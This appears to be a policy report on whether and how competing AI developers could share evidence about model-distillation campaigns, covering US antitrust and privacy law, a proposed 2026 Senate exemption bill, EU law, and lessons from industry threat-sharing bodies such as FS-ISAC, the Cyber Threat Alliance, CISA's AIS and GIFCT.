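Distillation is not clearly illegal, according to Tiwari, who reviews the four main legal theories in an article for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website. Developers would have a stronger case for acting together if it were.

- Copyright probably does not protect the answers. An American appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.
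- Trade secret law protects secrets, and a provider sells its model's answers to the public. But in *Compulife v. Newman*, an appeals court found that using a bot to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website was improper, although anyone could look up a single quote.
- Contract law is the most direct tool, but a provider's terms bind only the customer who accepted them, so a laboratory that buys logs from a data vendor may have breached no contract.
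- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. A customer with a valid account has permission to use the system, even if the purpose is forbidden.

Tiwari mostly considers a paying customer who uses real accounts and obeys the usage limits. In the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI reported, the operators used false registrations and bypassed safeguards, so the providers would have considerably stronger claims of improper access or fraud. SenseTime's purchase of transcripts from vendors is closer to the gap that Tiwari identifies.

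Courts have not settled whether distillation is legal, so a company that labels a customer a thief in a shared record is taking a position on an open legal question. The company can avoid this by recording only which prompts the account sent and on which dates, since those facts are accurate whether or not distillation is legal.

Congress may settle what companies can share about foreign extractors before it does so for domestic ones. Tiwari notes that H.R. 8283 and the Senate's BLADE Act both target foreign adversaries and do not cover an American company that copies an American competitor. In November, lawmakers were considering adding provisions from the BLADE Act to the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

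### The collaboration bill of July 2026

A separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information and assistance about covered AI security risks, and they could agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce those risks. Schiff, a Democrat, and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a House version the same day.

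The bill lists six covered risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or deploy chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health.
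- AI substantially weakens people's ability to oversee it or shut it down.
- AI improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries.

This list covers extraction by a private Chinese company less clearly than the sponsors' summary suggests. The American agencies alleged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction campaigns, but awareness falls short of owning, controlling or directing the companies behind them. A developer that shared evidence about Moonshot might have to show more than the agencies alleged, or rely on another item on the list, perhaps by arguing that the student model could help build cyber weapons. The bill makes this easier by covering potential harm and protecting efforts to investigate it, so the engineer probably wouldn't need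 to know who controlled the 600 accounts before sharing their addresses.

Companies would have to show that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk. Any other purpose could account for no more than an insubstantial part of the action. This could be difficult to show because a developer that stops extraction also protects its sales, and a court could regard that as either a side effect of a security measure or a second purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses would help members meet the requirement because it already limits recipients to defensive work.

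The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so a company that was sued would have to prove these points. Recipients would also need internal controls that limit other uses of the information. A company would want to record why it sent each item and who could see it. A standing mechanism could keep these records automatically, but two engineers exchanging evidence by email probably would not keep them.

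Before a joint delay or limit, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. The bill requires no approval or waiting period, and it keeps the notice from the public. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the conduct if the companies failed to prove their defence, or if the conduct was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall.

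It is unclear whether the bill would let developers jointly block an extractor. Schiff's summary says boycotts stay illegal, but in the bill's text the ban on boycotts restricts only the provision on sharing information. The other provision protects agreements that limit the "use" of AI, and four developers that notified the department might argue that banning an extractor is such a limit. If the sponsors want boycotts to remain illegal in every case, they should apply the ban to both provisions.

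| What the companies do | Without an exemption | Under the 2015 Act, if it covers the extraction | Under the 2026 bill, if it covers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a network address | Rule of reason, very low risk | Protected | Protected |
| Name a customer | Rule of reason, some risk | Probably protected for one suspect, but not for a customer list | Probably protected, if recipients control its use |
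| Agree to block the customer | Possibly illegal per se | Not protected | Not protected as sharing, but arguable as a limit on use |
| Agree to delay a release | Possibly illegal per se | Not protected | Protected after notice |

The bill has not advanced far. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists no action after the House referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Their prospects may not be bad. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both houses in November, which puts Schiff and Whitesides in the majority, and that Whitesides will help lead a new cross-party group on AI safety.

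### The case against an exemption

The strongest public criticism came in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" if companies request regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

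Smaller companies have similar worries. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that the rules for AI cannot be "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". A Chamber of Commerce expert cited "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

These criticisms mostly concern coordination on the pace or rules of AI development. The Chamber had asked its experts about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, and Gomez was responding to Amodei. Neither addressed the sharing of evidence, such as a weekly list of proxy addresses. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, made a similar distinction. He opposed an exemption but argued that legitimate collaboration on security doesn't need one "because the antitrust laws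 don't prohibit that kind of work", Mondaq reports. The bill is open to the broader criticism because it also protects joint delays. A version limited to exchanging evidence would be easier to defend, but it would disappoint supporters who consider joint delays necessary.

Open-weight developers and researchers have a more specific reason to worry. AI Central warns that with shared safety standards, "the same mechanism that guards against dangerous models can also guard against competitive ones". The bill's definition of unauthorised access includes "systematic querying or automated extraction designed to distill, replicate, or reconstruct model capabilities". A university team that tests defences against extraction does this kind of querying, and so might a small company that publishes its model's weights and undercuts the large providers on price. If one provider bans the team and reports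 it, and three others then ban it too, the team can no longer study any of the four providers' models.

Just Security replies that companies would bear the burden of proof and remain liable for anything beyond good-faith work on covered risks, and that smaller developers could use the exemption too. These safeguards would matter in court, but the banned team might never learn that the four decisions had a common source, so it would struggle to sue. An exchange should therefore require members to check a report against their own records before acting on it, notify any customer they ban, and offer an appeal.

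Two statements from September support the suspicion that rivalry, rather than antitrust law, is the companies' main obstacle to sharing. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Stanley Woodward, who had taken over the antitrust division, offered any leading laboratory a meeting about its concerns and said none had requested one. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

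Neither statement proves that the companies' fears are invented. Lehane was speaking about safety in general, and Meserole had publicly asked Congress for guidance in June. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often privately cite their lawyers' caution, which is plausible but hard to check. The fears are most reasonable about joint blocking and delays, and least convincing as a reason to withhold addresses. The agencies' statement has covered sharing addresses in substance since 2014, and Kanter and Woodward both seem to consider it lawful.

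Most of the Chamber's experts wanted guidance without an exemption. Supporters of the bill reply that guidance can't stop a lawsuit by a state or a private plaintiff, and that Congress passed the 2015 Act only 20 months after the agencies' statement because the statement had left too much doubt. Guidance that named addresses, prompt codes and bypass methods would still be worth having first, because it would be quicker to write than a law and would show how much of the companies' reluctance to share came from antitrust concerns.

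### Customers' privacy and false accusations

An antitrust exemption would leave other legal risks in place. Before a company shares an indicator, the 2015 Act requires it to remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. This requirement does little to protect a suspected extractor, because the suspect's account details are often the evidence.

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 American privacy law, may also apply, although whether it covers chatbots is unsettled. It generally lets a communications provider give account records, such as network addresses, to another company. The provider needs a legal exception to give those records to the government, or to give the contents of messages, such as prompts, to anyone. One exception covers disclosures needed to protect the provider's own rights or property. This exception fits a request for help with the provider's own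 case better than a warning that mainly protects a competitor.

False accusations may be more common than a good detector's error rate suggests. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, 50 of whom are extractors. Its test catches 90% of the extractors and wrongly flags only 0.3% of everyone else. The test then flags 45 extractors and about 300 innocent customers, so about 87% of the flagged customers are innocent. The list may still help the provider choose which accounts to examine, but sending it to competitors as a list of extractors would be reckless.

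A company that loses business because of such a list might sue for defamation. Many American states protect statements made in good faith to people with a common interest in the subject, such as businesses warning one another about fraud. A sender generally loses this protection if it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. A sender can reduce the risk by reporting what it observed, stating how confident it is and correcting mistakes promptly. The 2015 Act's protection from lawsuits would help if it covered the record. The 2026 bill would not help, because it exempts companies only from antitrust law.

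### European law

An American exemption would not protect companies from European law. The large American providers sell in the EU, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition by their object or effect. The distinction between object and effect resembles the American one between conduct that is illegal in itself and conduct that courts judge by its results. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, exchanging future prices or production plans can be a restriction by object. Sharing technical evidence of an attack is much safer, but an agreement to cut off a customer would need a strong justification.

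Companies can defend a restrictive agreement under Article 101(3) if it brings benefits such as technical progress, passes a fair share of them to consumers, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition. If an exchange of addresses were found to restrict competition, it could probably meet these conditions. A joint ban would be harder to justify, because each company can read the same evidence and decide alone.

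The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, affects even the least risky of the four cases. The Court of Justice held in *Breyer* (2016) that a dynamic IP address can be personal data if the company that holds it has legal means of identifying the user. A provider may process such data for a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's rights, and the GDPR names fraud prevention and network security as examples. The provider would still have to share no more than necessary, set a deletion date and ensure that any transfer outside the EU was lawful. The GDPR also protects the names of individual researchers, such as those to whom Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts, but not the names of companies.

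The EU's NIS2 directive also requires member states to let companies in important sectors, including cloud computing, share information about cyber threats voluntarily, but it does not override the GDPR. EU law defines a cyber threat broadly, as something that could harm network and information systems, their users or other people. Whether this definition covers commercial copying is about as uncertain as it is under the 2015 Act.

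These rules make it harder to keep data sharing secret. A provider that receives personal data from a competitor normally has to inform the person within a month, unless doing so would seriously undermine the purpose of using the data. People can also ask a company what data it holds about them and where it came from, so a banned European customer could, with some exceptions, find out which competitor reported the account.

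## How similar arrangements in cybersecurity and online safety have fared

Banks, security companies and social media platforms exchanged evidence with their competitors long before AI developers had to worry about model extraction. Four of their arrangements began at least nine years ago, long enough to see whether companies kept using them: a membership body for financial firms, an alliance of security companies, a free government programme and a shared database of terrorist content.

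### A membership body for banks

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) began in 1999 in response to a 1998 presidential directive, but its member firms fund it, according to the ISAO Standards Organization. Dues depend on a firm's industry and size, and larger firms get more in return. Members in the top tier get unlimited logins to FS-ISAC's intelligence library, while those in the bottom tier get one. Some smaller firms pay extra for an automated feed. FS-ISAC also holds a confidential monthly meeting for the security chiefs of larger members.

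FS-ISAC members exchange warnings about attacks, profiles of attackers and technical analysis, and can talk on a secure chat service. FS-ISAC does not attribute data to a member without its permission, so a bank can report a break-in without revealing to its competitors that it was the victim. Members have to follow operating rules and sharing protocols, but FS-ISAC does not appear to require a minimum contribution.

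A firm can therefore pay its dues and share nothing. This does less damage than free riding in the earlier three-firm example, because the dues still help fund the analysts and the platform. It also seems to be common. RH-ISAC, the equivalent body for retailers and hotels, reported that 59% of its members actively shared intelligence in 2025, so about two in five only received it. RH-ISAC still kept operating, and the members who did share sent nearly 20,000 items.

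FS-ISAC's *2025 Year in Review* gives examples of how members use the information they receive. Two reports about North Koreans who pose as remote IT workers helped one firm identify a person who had applied for 12 of its engineering jobs. Another firm learned of a data breach at a supplier early enough to act before the news broke. FS-ISAC chose these examples itself, so they can't show how often warnings help.

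The change in use over time is harder to establish. FS-ISAC now has more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries. An undated entry from the ISAO Standards Organization lists nearly 7,000, so membership may have fallen, or the counting method may have changed. The review does not report how many indicators were shared or how many members shared them.

### A daily quota for security companies

The Cyber Threat Alliance requires contributions from its members. Palo Alto Networks and several competitors founded it in 2014, according to the company's *We Can't Do It Alone* (2023). In February 2017 it became an independent nonprofit with six founding members, including Cisco, Fortinet and Symantec. Members pay fees that rise with their revenue.

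Each member must also earn at least 10,000 points a day, the alliance's president, Michael Daniel, told Computerworld. An observable (a piece of technical evidence such as an internet address or a malware file) earns five points if it is new to the alliance. Each piece of context, such as the group behind an attack or the industry it targeted, earns ten. The scoring favours well-explained evidence over bulk, since a member could meet the quota with 286 new addresses that each had three pieces of context, but would need 2,000 new addresses without any.

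Members appear to have kept up with the quota. During the pandemic they shared 350,000 to 400,000 observables a day, according to Dark Reading's *Cyber Threat Alliance Extends Membership to 6+ Leading Cybersecurity Companies*. A later post from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, marked the alliance's ninth anniversary. Neither source reports how many attacks the shared evidence stopped, and the points don't measure that.

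A quota like this would not work for model extraction. If the engineer in the tax-law example adds two pieces of context to each of the 40 network addresses she has, the addresses earn 40 × (5 + 20) = 1,000 points, a tenth of what the alliance expects in one day. Security companies can meet a daily quota because they collect malware from millions of customers' machines. An AI developer may go weeks without seeing a new campaign, and a quota would then encourage it to report customers who merely use its model heavily. The developer could instead confirm each month that it has searched for extraction and sent what it found, even if it found nothing.

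Another feature would transfer more easily. When the alliance relaunched, it planned to give members more access as they contributed more valuable evidence, The Hans India (2017) reported. This resembles the contributors-only rule in the free-rider model, but access is graded, so a member with little evidence to share would not lose access entirely.

Members also send one another research 24 to 72 hours before they publish it, and had done so more than 675 times by the time of Dark Reading's article. The sender gives up little by sharing early because it has already decided to publish. An early copy of Anthropic's or OpenAI's September report would have given the other developers a day or more to block the tricks for recovering hidden reasoning before extractors could read about them.

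Daniel told eWeek journalist Kerner that he wanted security vendors to compete on how they use intelligence rather than on what intelligence they hold. This makes sense for companies that sell protection, since each can build a better product from the same evidence, but AI developers don't sell protection.

### A government programme that lost most of its users

CISA set up Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 under the information-sharing law Congress passed in 2015. The government funds it, participation is free, and participants don't have to share anything themselves. They include federal agencies, companies and foreign partners, and they can send suggested defences as well as indicators.

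The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, had to review the exchange every two years. The following figures are rounded from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
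| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The number of indicators fell by 93% in two years and then recovered almost completely, but the recovery looks less successful given who sent them.

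The fall in 2022 happened mostly because one federal agency, which had been supplying about nine million indicators, stopped over security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS, according to The Washington Times (2024). One cybersecurity platform accounted for most of the recovery in 2024. It joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants.

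Without that platform's indicators, the open collection grew only from about 514,000 in 2023 to about 545,000 in 2024. The 10.3 million total is also inflated. It adds up three collections, and the platform put more than four million indicators into each of the two largest, so CISA probably counted most of them twice.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or around $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants, although CISA also passes some of the data to other federal agencies indirectly. In September 2025 CISA had no immediate plan to close the programme, but it agreed to weigh the costs and benefits of keeping it.

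The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA's failure to recruit and retain them. The quality of the data may also have driven participants away, though nobody has shown that it did. In a review of 2019 and 2020, when participation was still growing, the inspector general found that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", as quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system under 2015 cyber*. A year later, half the participants had left.

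CISA officials later said that participants could handle the volume but struggled to pick out what applied to their own sector. Some ignored unsorted data and preferred feeds made for their industry. CISA has since added a score to every indicator so that recipients can filter them. Extraction signals sent through a general government channel could be overlooked in the same way, because an aggregator that needs 40 proxy addresses is unlikely to look for them among ten million malware records.

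In 2023, CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators with a small number of infrastructure companies. It stopped in 2024 because it judged that the likely successes did not justify the cost of the technology and staff. This is another reason for agencies to give providers addresses they can check rather than classified intelligence about extraction.

### A shared database of terrorist content

Of the four arrangements, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) most resembles a group of rival AI developers. Israel Hayom (2024) reports that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in June 2017 under pressure from American and European governments. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) counts 39 members. Anthropic joined in 2025, so at least one leading AI developer already belongs to such a body.

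The main tool is a database of hashes, and it works as follows:

1. A member finds a terrorist video on its service and computes a hash of it.
2. If the video meets GIFCT's written criteria, the member adds the hash to the database, without any data about the user who posted it.
3. A user uploads the same video to a second member's service, which computes a hash and finds the match.
4. A reviewer at the second company looks at the video and decides what to do under that company's own rules.

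Adding a hash to GIFCT's shared database never removes anything from another member's service. Separating sharing from enforcement in this way would suit extraction well, because it avoids a joint decision to ban customers and lets the company receiving the evidence catch the sender's mistakes. GIFCT also admits only companies that can handle user appeals and regularly publish figures on the content they remove.

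Members have slowly widened the criteria. They began with images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, added attackers' live streams in 2019, and later added manifestos and branded propaganda. Each company defines terrorism a little differently, so they kept to severe material that most of them agreed on.

The database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, around 123,500 more than a year before. But one video can have many hashes, so the number of distinct items is more informative, as the smaller figure was with AIS. That number was about 408,000, the same as GIFCT (2025) gave for the end of 2024. Members may have removed as many items as they added, or most of the new hashes may have been altered copies of videos already in the database.

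Only about 2% of the hashes have feedback from another member, so the rest rely on the submitter's judgment. Nearly all of that feedback agrees with the original label, but members probably don't choose at random which hashes to comment on, so it may not represent the rest. Members also delete hashes when they no longer keep the content behind them, because nobody can then check whether the label was right. Nobody could check the label on a shared prompt code either once the sender had deleted the prompt.

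GIFCT relied on funding from its founding companies for its first several years, then made dues compulsory for all members in 2025. It took in about $3.8 million that year and spent about $216,000 on the database and its incident response work, not counting general staff and office costs. Members pay the cost of connecting their own systems, and 23 services, not including Anthropic, had connected or were doing so.

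X (formerly Twitter), a founding member of GIFCT, ended its membership in 2025. GIFCT said X left to concentrate on its internal safety work. In 2024, according to a Sunday Times report relayed by Khaleej Times, other members thought X's board seat was damaging GIFCT's credibility because of Hamas material on the platform. GIFCT lost a very large source of evidence but still had 39 members at the end of 2025, because seven others had joined. A group of six AI developers would have much more trouble replacing a member.

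### The four side by side

| | FS-ISAC | Cyber Threat Alliance | AIS | GIFCT database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What started it | Presidential directive of 1998 | Competing security companies | Act of Congress in 2015 | Government pressure on platforms |
| Who pays | Members, by industry and size | Members, by revenue | US government | Founders at first, now all members |
| Required contribution | Apparently none | 10,000 points a day | None | None mentioned |
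| What members exchange | Alerts, analysis, feeds and chat | Malware, addresses and context | Indicators and defences | Hashes of images, videos and documents |
| Change in use | Over 5,000 firms, trend unclear | Six members in 2017, more since | 304 participants in 2020, 105 in 2024 | Four members in 2017, 39 in 2025 |

AIS, the only arrangement in clear decline, is free and requires nothing of its members. Fees and quotas may help keep members committed, since a company that pays for a service has a reason to check whether it is any good. But this comparison can't prove it, because AIS is also the only arrangement run by a government and the only one meant to serve every industry at once.

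### Why feeds overlap so little

None of the four publishes a measure of how much its evidence adds to what members already know. Researchers have tried to measure this for threat-intelligence feeds, which are regularly updated lists of suspicious addresses, domains and files. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of malware hashes. Most of the feeds shared few entries with one another, and the larger feeds did not simply contain the smaller ones. Feeds meant to list machines that scan the internet for weaknesses missed most of the scanners that a large monitoring network had detected.

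Paying for the data doesn't seem to solve this. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors and found almost no overlap between their feeds. Even for 22 hacking groups that both vendors tracked, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4%, depending on the type of indicator. When an indicator did appear in both feeds, the slower vendor listed it about a month after the faster one, by which time an extractor's proxy address would be useless.

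Low overlap has several possible explanations, and they lead to opposite conclusions about sharing. Suppose two AI providers each list 1,000 addresses that they suspect of extraction, and 30 are on both lists. If each list is a random sample of the same pool of addresses, then each covers about 3% of the pool. The pool must contain about

1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 33,000

addresses. Combining the lists would raise coverage from 3% to about 6%. The providers would gain something from each other, but even together they would miss nearly everything.

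The extractors might instead use separate addresses for each provider. Both lists could then be almost complete, but exchanging them would block nothing because the first provider's addresses would never appear in the second provider's traffic. Or most entries might be wrong, and only the 30 shared addresses might belong to extractors.

The overlap is 3% under every explanation, so it can't show which one is right. To find out, the second provider has to search its own traffic for the first provider's addresses and investigate the matches. If it finds 200 matches and confirms extraction behind 150, the list is very useful despite the low overlap, but if it confirms only five, acting on the list would mostly inconvenience customers. High overlap isn't necessarily good either, since both lists may have been copied from the same source.

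However, checks on shared data can be too strict. In *Helping Hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a group of over 4,000 volunteers who collected domains that criminals were using to exploit the pandemic. An automatic check let a domain onto the group's blocklist only if enough existing security tools already flagged it. This kept mistakes low but rejected many of the volunteers' own discoveries. The list filled up with ordinary phishing sites, and at most 3.6% of its domains were related to COVID-19.

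The COVID-19 domains were a small part of the list but the most valuable, because only a quarter of them were already in existing tools when the group listed them, compared with 58% of the whole list. An exchange on extraction that required two providers to have seen the same account before warning a third would make the same mistake by holding back evidence that only one provider had. It could instead pass on the unconfirmed signal, clearly labeled, and let the recipient investigate.

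### Formal bodies and personal contacts

The engineer who emailed an acquaintance about 600 suspicious accounts got an answer without joining a formal body. Many security specialists work this way, and there is little direct evidence on whether a formal body does better. A good comparison would follow the same kind of warning through both channels and record how long it took to arrive and whether the recipient found anything. But personal exchanges leave few records, partly because the people involved prefer it that way.

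It is somewhat clearer what practitioners want from shared evidence. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence. Poor coverage bothered them less than the researchers had expected. They cared more about saving their analysts' time, and they mostly judged sources by informal impressions. The sample is small and limited to people who had already chosen to buy such a service, but their answers fit the complaints about AIS. Their answers also support relying on a trusted colleague, who will usually know which details matter and can answer questions about them.

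The formal bodies also put a good deal of effort into personal contact. About 24,000 people belong to FS-ISAC's groups for particular regions, jobs and types of firm, and roughly 5,000 attended its events in person in 2025. One member told FS-ISAC that the best thing about it was that "our peers become our consultants". AIS has agreements, software and a data format but much less of this contact, and CISA officials admit that many federal agencies are reluctant to share with everyone in the programme. Some share only with other federal agencies.

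The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) shows how a standing mechanism and bilateral or ad hoc exchange can work together. In 2025 it convened investigators from member companies, who concluded that sharing hashes was not enough. A terrorist group may post a link on one service, recruit on another and raise money on a third, and no hash connects the three. GIFCT then drafted a non-disclosure agreement, which it expected members to adopt in 2026, so that investigators could exchange other kinds of signals. The companies already had a shared database and a code of conduct for using it, but they still needed new terms for sharing a different type of evidence.

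The Frontier Model Forum could face the same problem, since its agreement doesn't explicitly cover extraction. It would help if the engineers who investigate extraction decided which fields its members exchange, and lawyers then wrote terms for those fields. People can learn through personal networks what is worth sharing, but these networks reach only people who already know one another, and an aggregator's security team may not know anyone at Anthropic.

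FS-ISAC works with one important outsider, Google, through a programme started in 2025 that speeds up action on FS-ISAC members' reports of scams on Google's services. Google can act on these reports without seeing everything that banks tell one another, and banks don't each need their own contact at Google. The Frontier Model Forum could make a similar arrangement with aggregators and cloud platforms.

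### What carries over to model extraction

Anonymity does not carry over to a small group of AI developers. An anonymous report to FS-ISAC could have come from almost any of its 5,000 members. If four AI developers share evidence, a company that receives an anonymous report knows that one of the other three sent it, and a prompt in the report that mentions Claude narrows the choice further. An operator can still remove customers' details, but it can do little to hide which company let thousands of fraudulent accounts through. Developers therefore have to be willing to tell rivals openly about their failures.

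A small group also depends heavily on each contributor. The inspector general worried that AIS relied on one company for most of its data. Even if four developers contributed equally to an exchange, losing any one would remove a quarter of the evidence. Their contributions would probably be less equal than that, because extractors prefer the best models. Written terms can require a member to give notice before it leaves, but they can't replace the evidence it would have contributed.

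The evidence also differs. A GIFCT reviewer can judge a matched video by watching it, but a reviewer at an AI company learns little from reading the matched tax-law prompt and has to look through the account's history, which may be private.

This makes GIFCT's narrow beginning a good model. AI developers could start with evidence they would all recognise as abuse, such as a prompt that tricks a model into revealing its hidden reasoning, or an address behind accounts with confirmed false identities. They could leave out heavy use alone, since much of it is innocent. Once they had seen how often recipients confirmed the clear cases, they would have some basis for deciding whether to add weaker signals.

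They would also need more feedback than GIFCT gets. A hash that no one else has checked may do little harm when a human reviewer will see the video anyway. With extraction, the recipient's verdict is often the only check on whether the sender was right. Recipients could report their verdicts in STIX sightings, and an exchange handling a few hundred signals a month could reasonably ask for a verdict on every match.

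The most encouraging lesson is that rivals do share information. The Cyber Threat Alliance's members sell competing products, and GIFCT's members compete for the same advertisers. But their adversaries are criminals and terrorists, who don't sell a cheaper version of the members' own product, whereas extractors do. The history of the four bodies doesn't show whether competition from extractors makes AI developers more or less willing to help one another.

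### The bodies that left no record

These lessons all come from arrangements that lasted long enough for somebody to write about them. Many others must have failed without a published account, as when a mailing list goes silent or a working group stops meeting. Looking only at the documented arrangements can make a feature seem like the cause of success when the failed ones had it too.

Suppose companies start 40 sharing groups and eight survive for a decade. Six of the eight survivors had a written agreement, as did 24 of the 32 groups that failed. The survival rate is therefore 20% both with an agreement (six of 30) and without one (two of ten). A researcher without records of the failures would see only that six of the eight survivors had an agreement, which would make agreements look important.

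The tests for a standing mechanism (written terms, a named operator and a routine channel) describe what a permanent arrangement looks like, but they don't guarantee that anyone will send useful evidence. AIS had all three while it lost two thirds of its participants.

The evidence on the surviving arrangements is also uneven. AIS looks worst partly because the law required an outside inspector to examine it. Most public information about the other three comes from the organisations themselves, their members and the trade press, and an annual review written to attract new members is unlikely to say much about those who stopped sharing. The inspector general's office asked 135 AIS participants for their views, but only ten replied, all private organisations. Those interviewed found AIS useful, but participants who had stopped using it were probably the least likely to reply.
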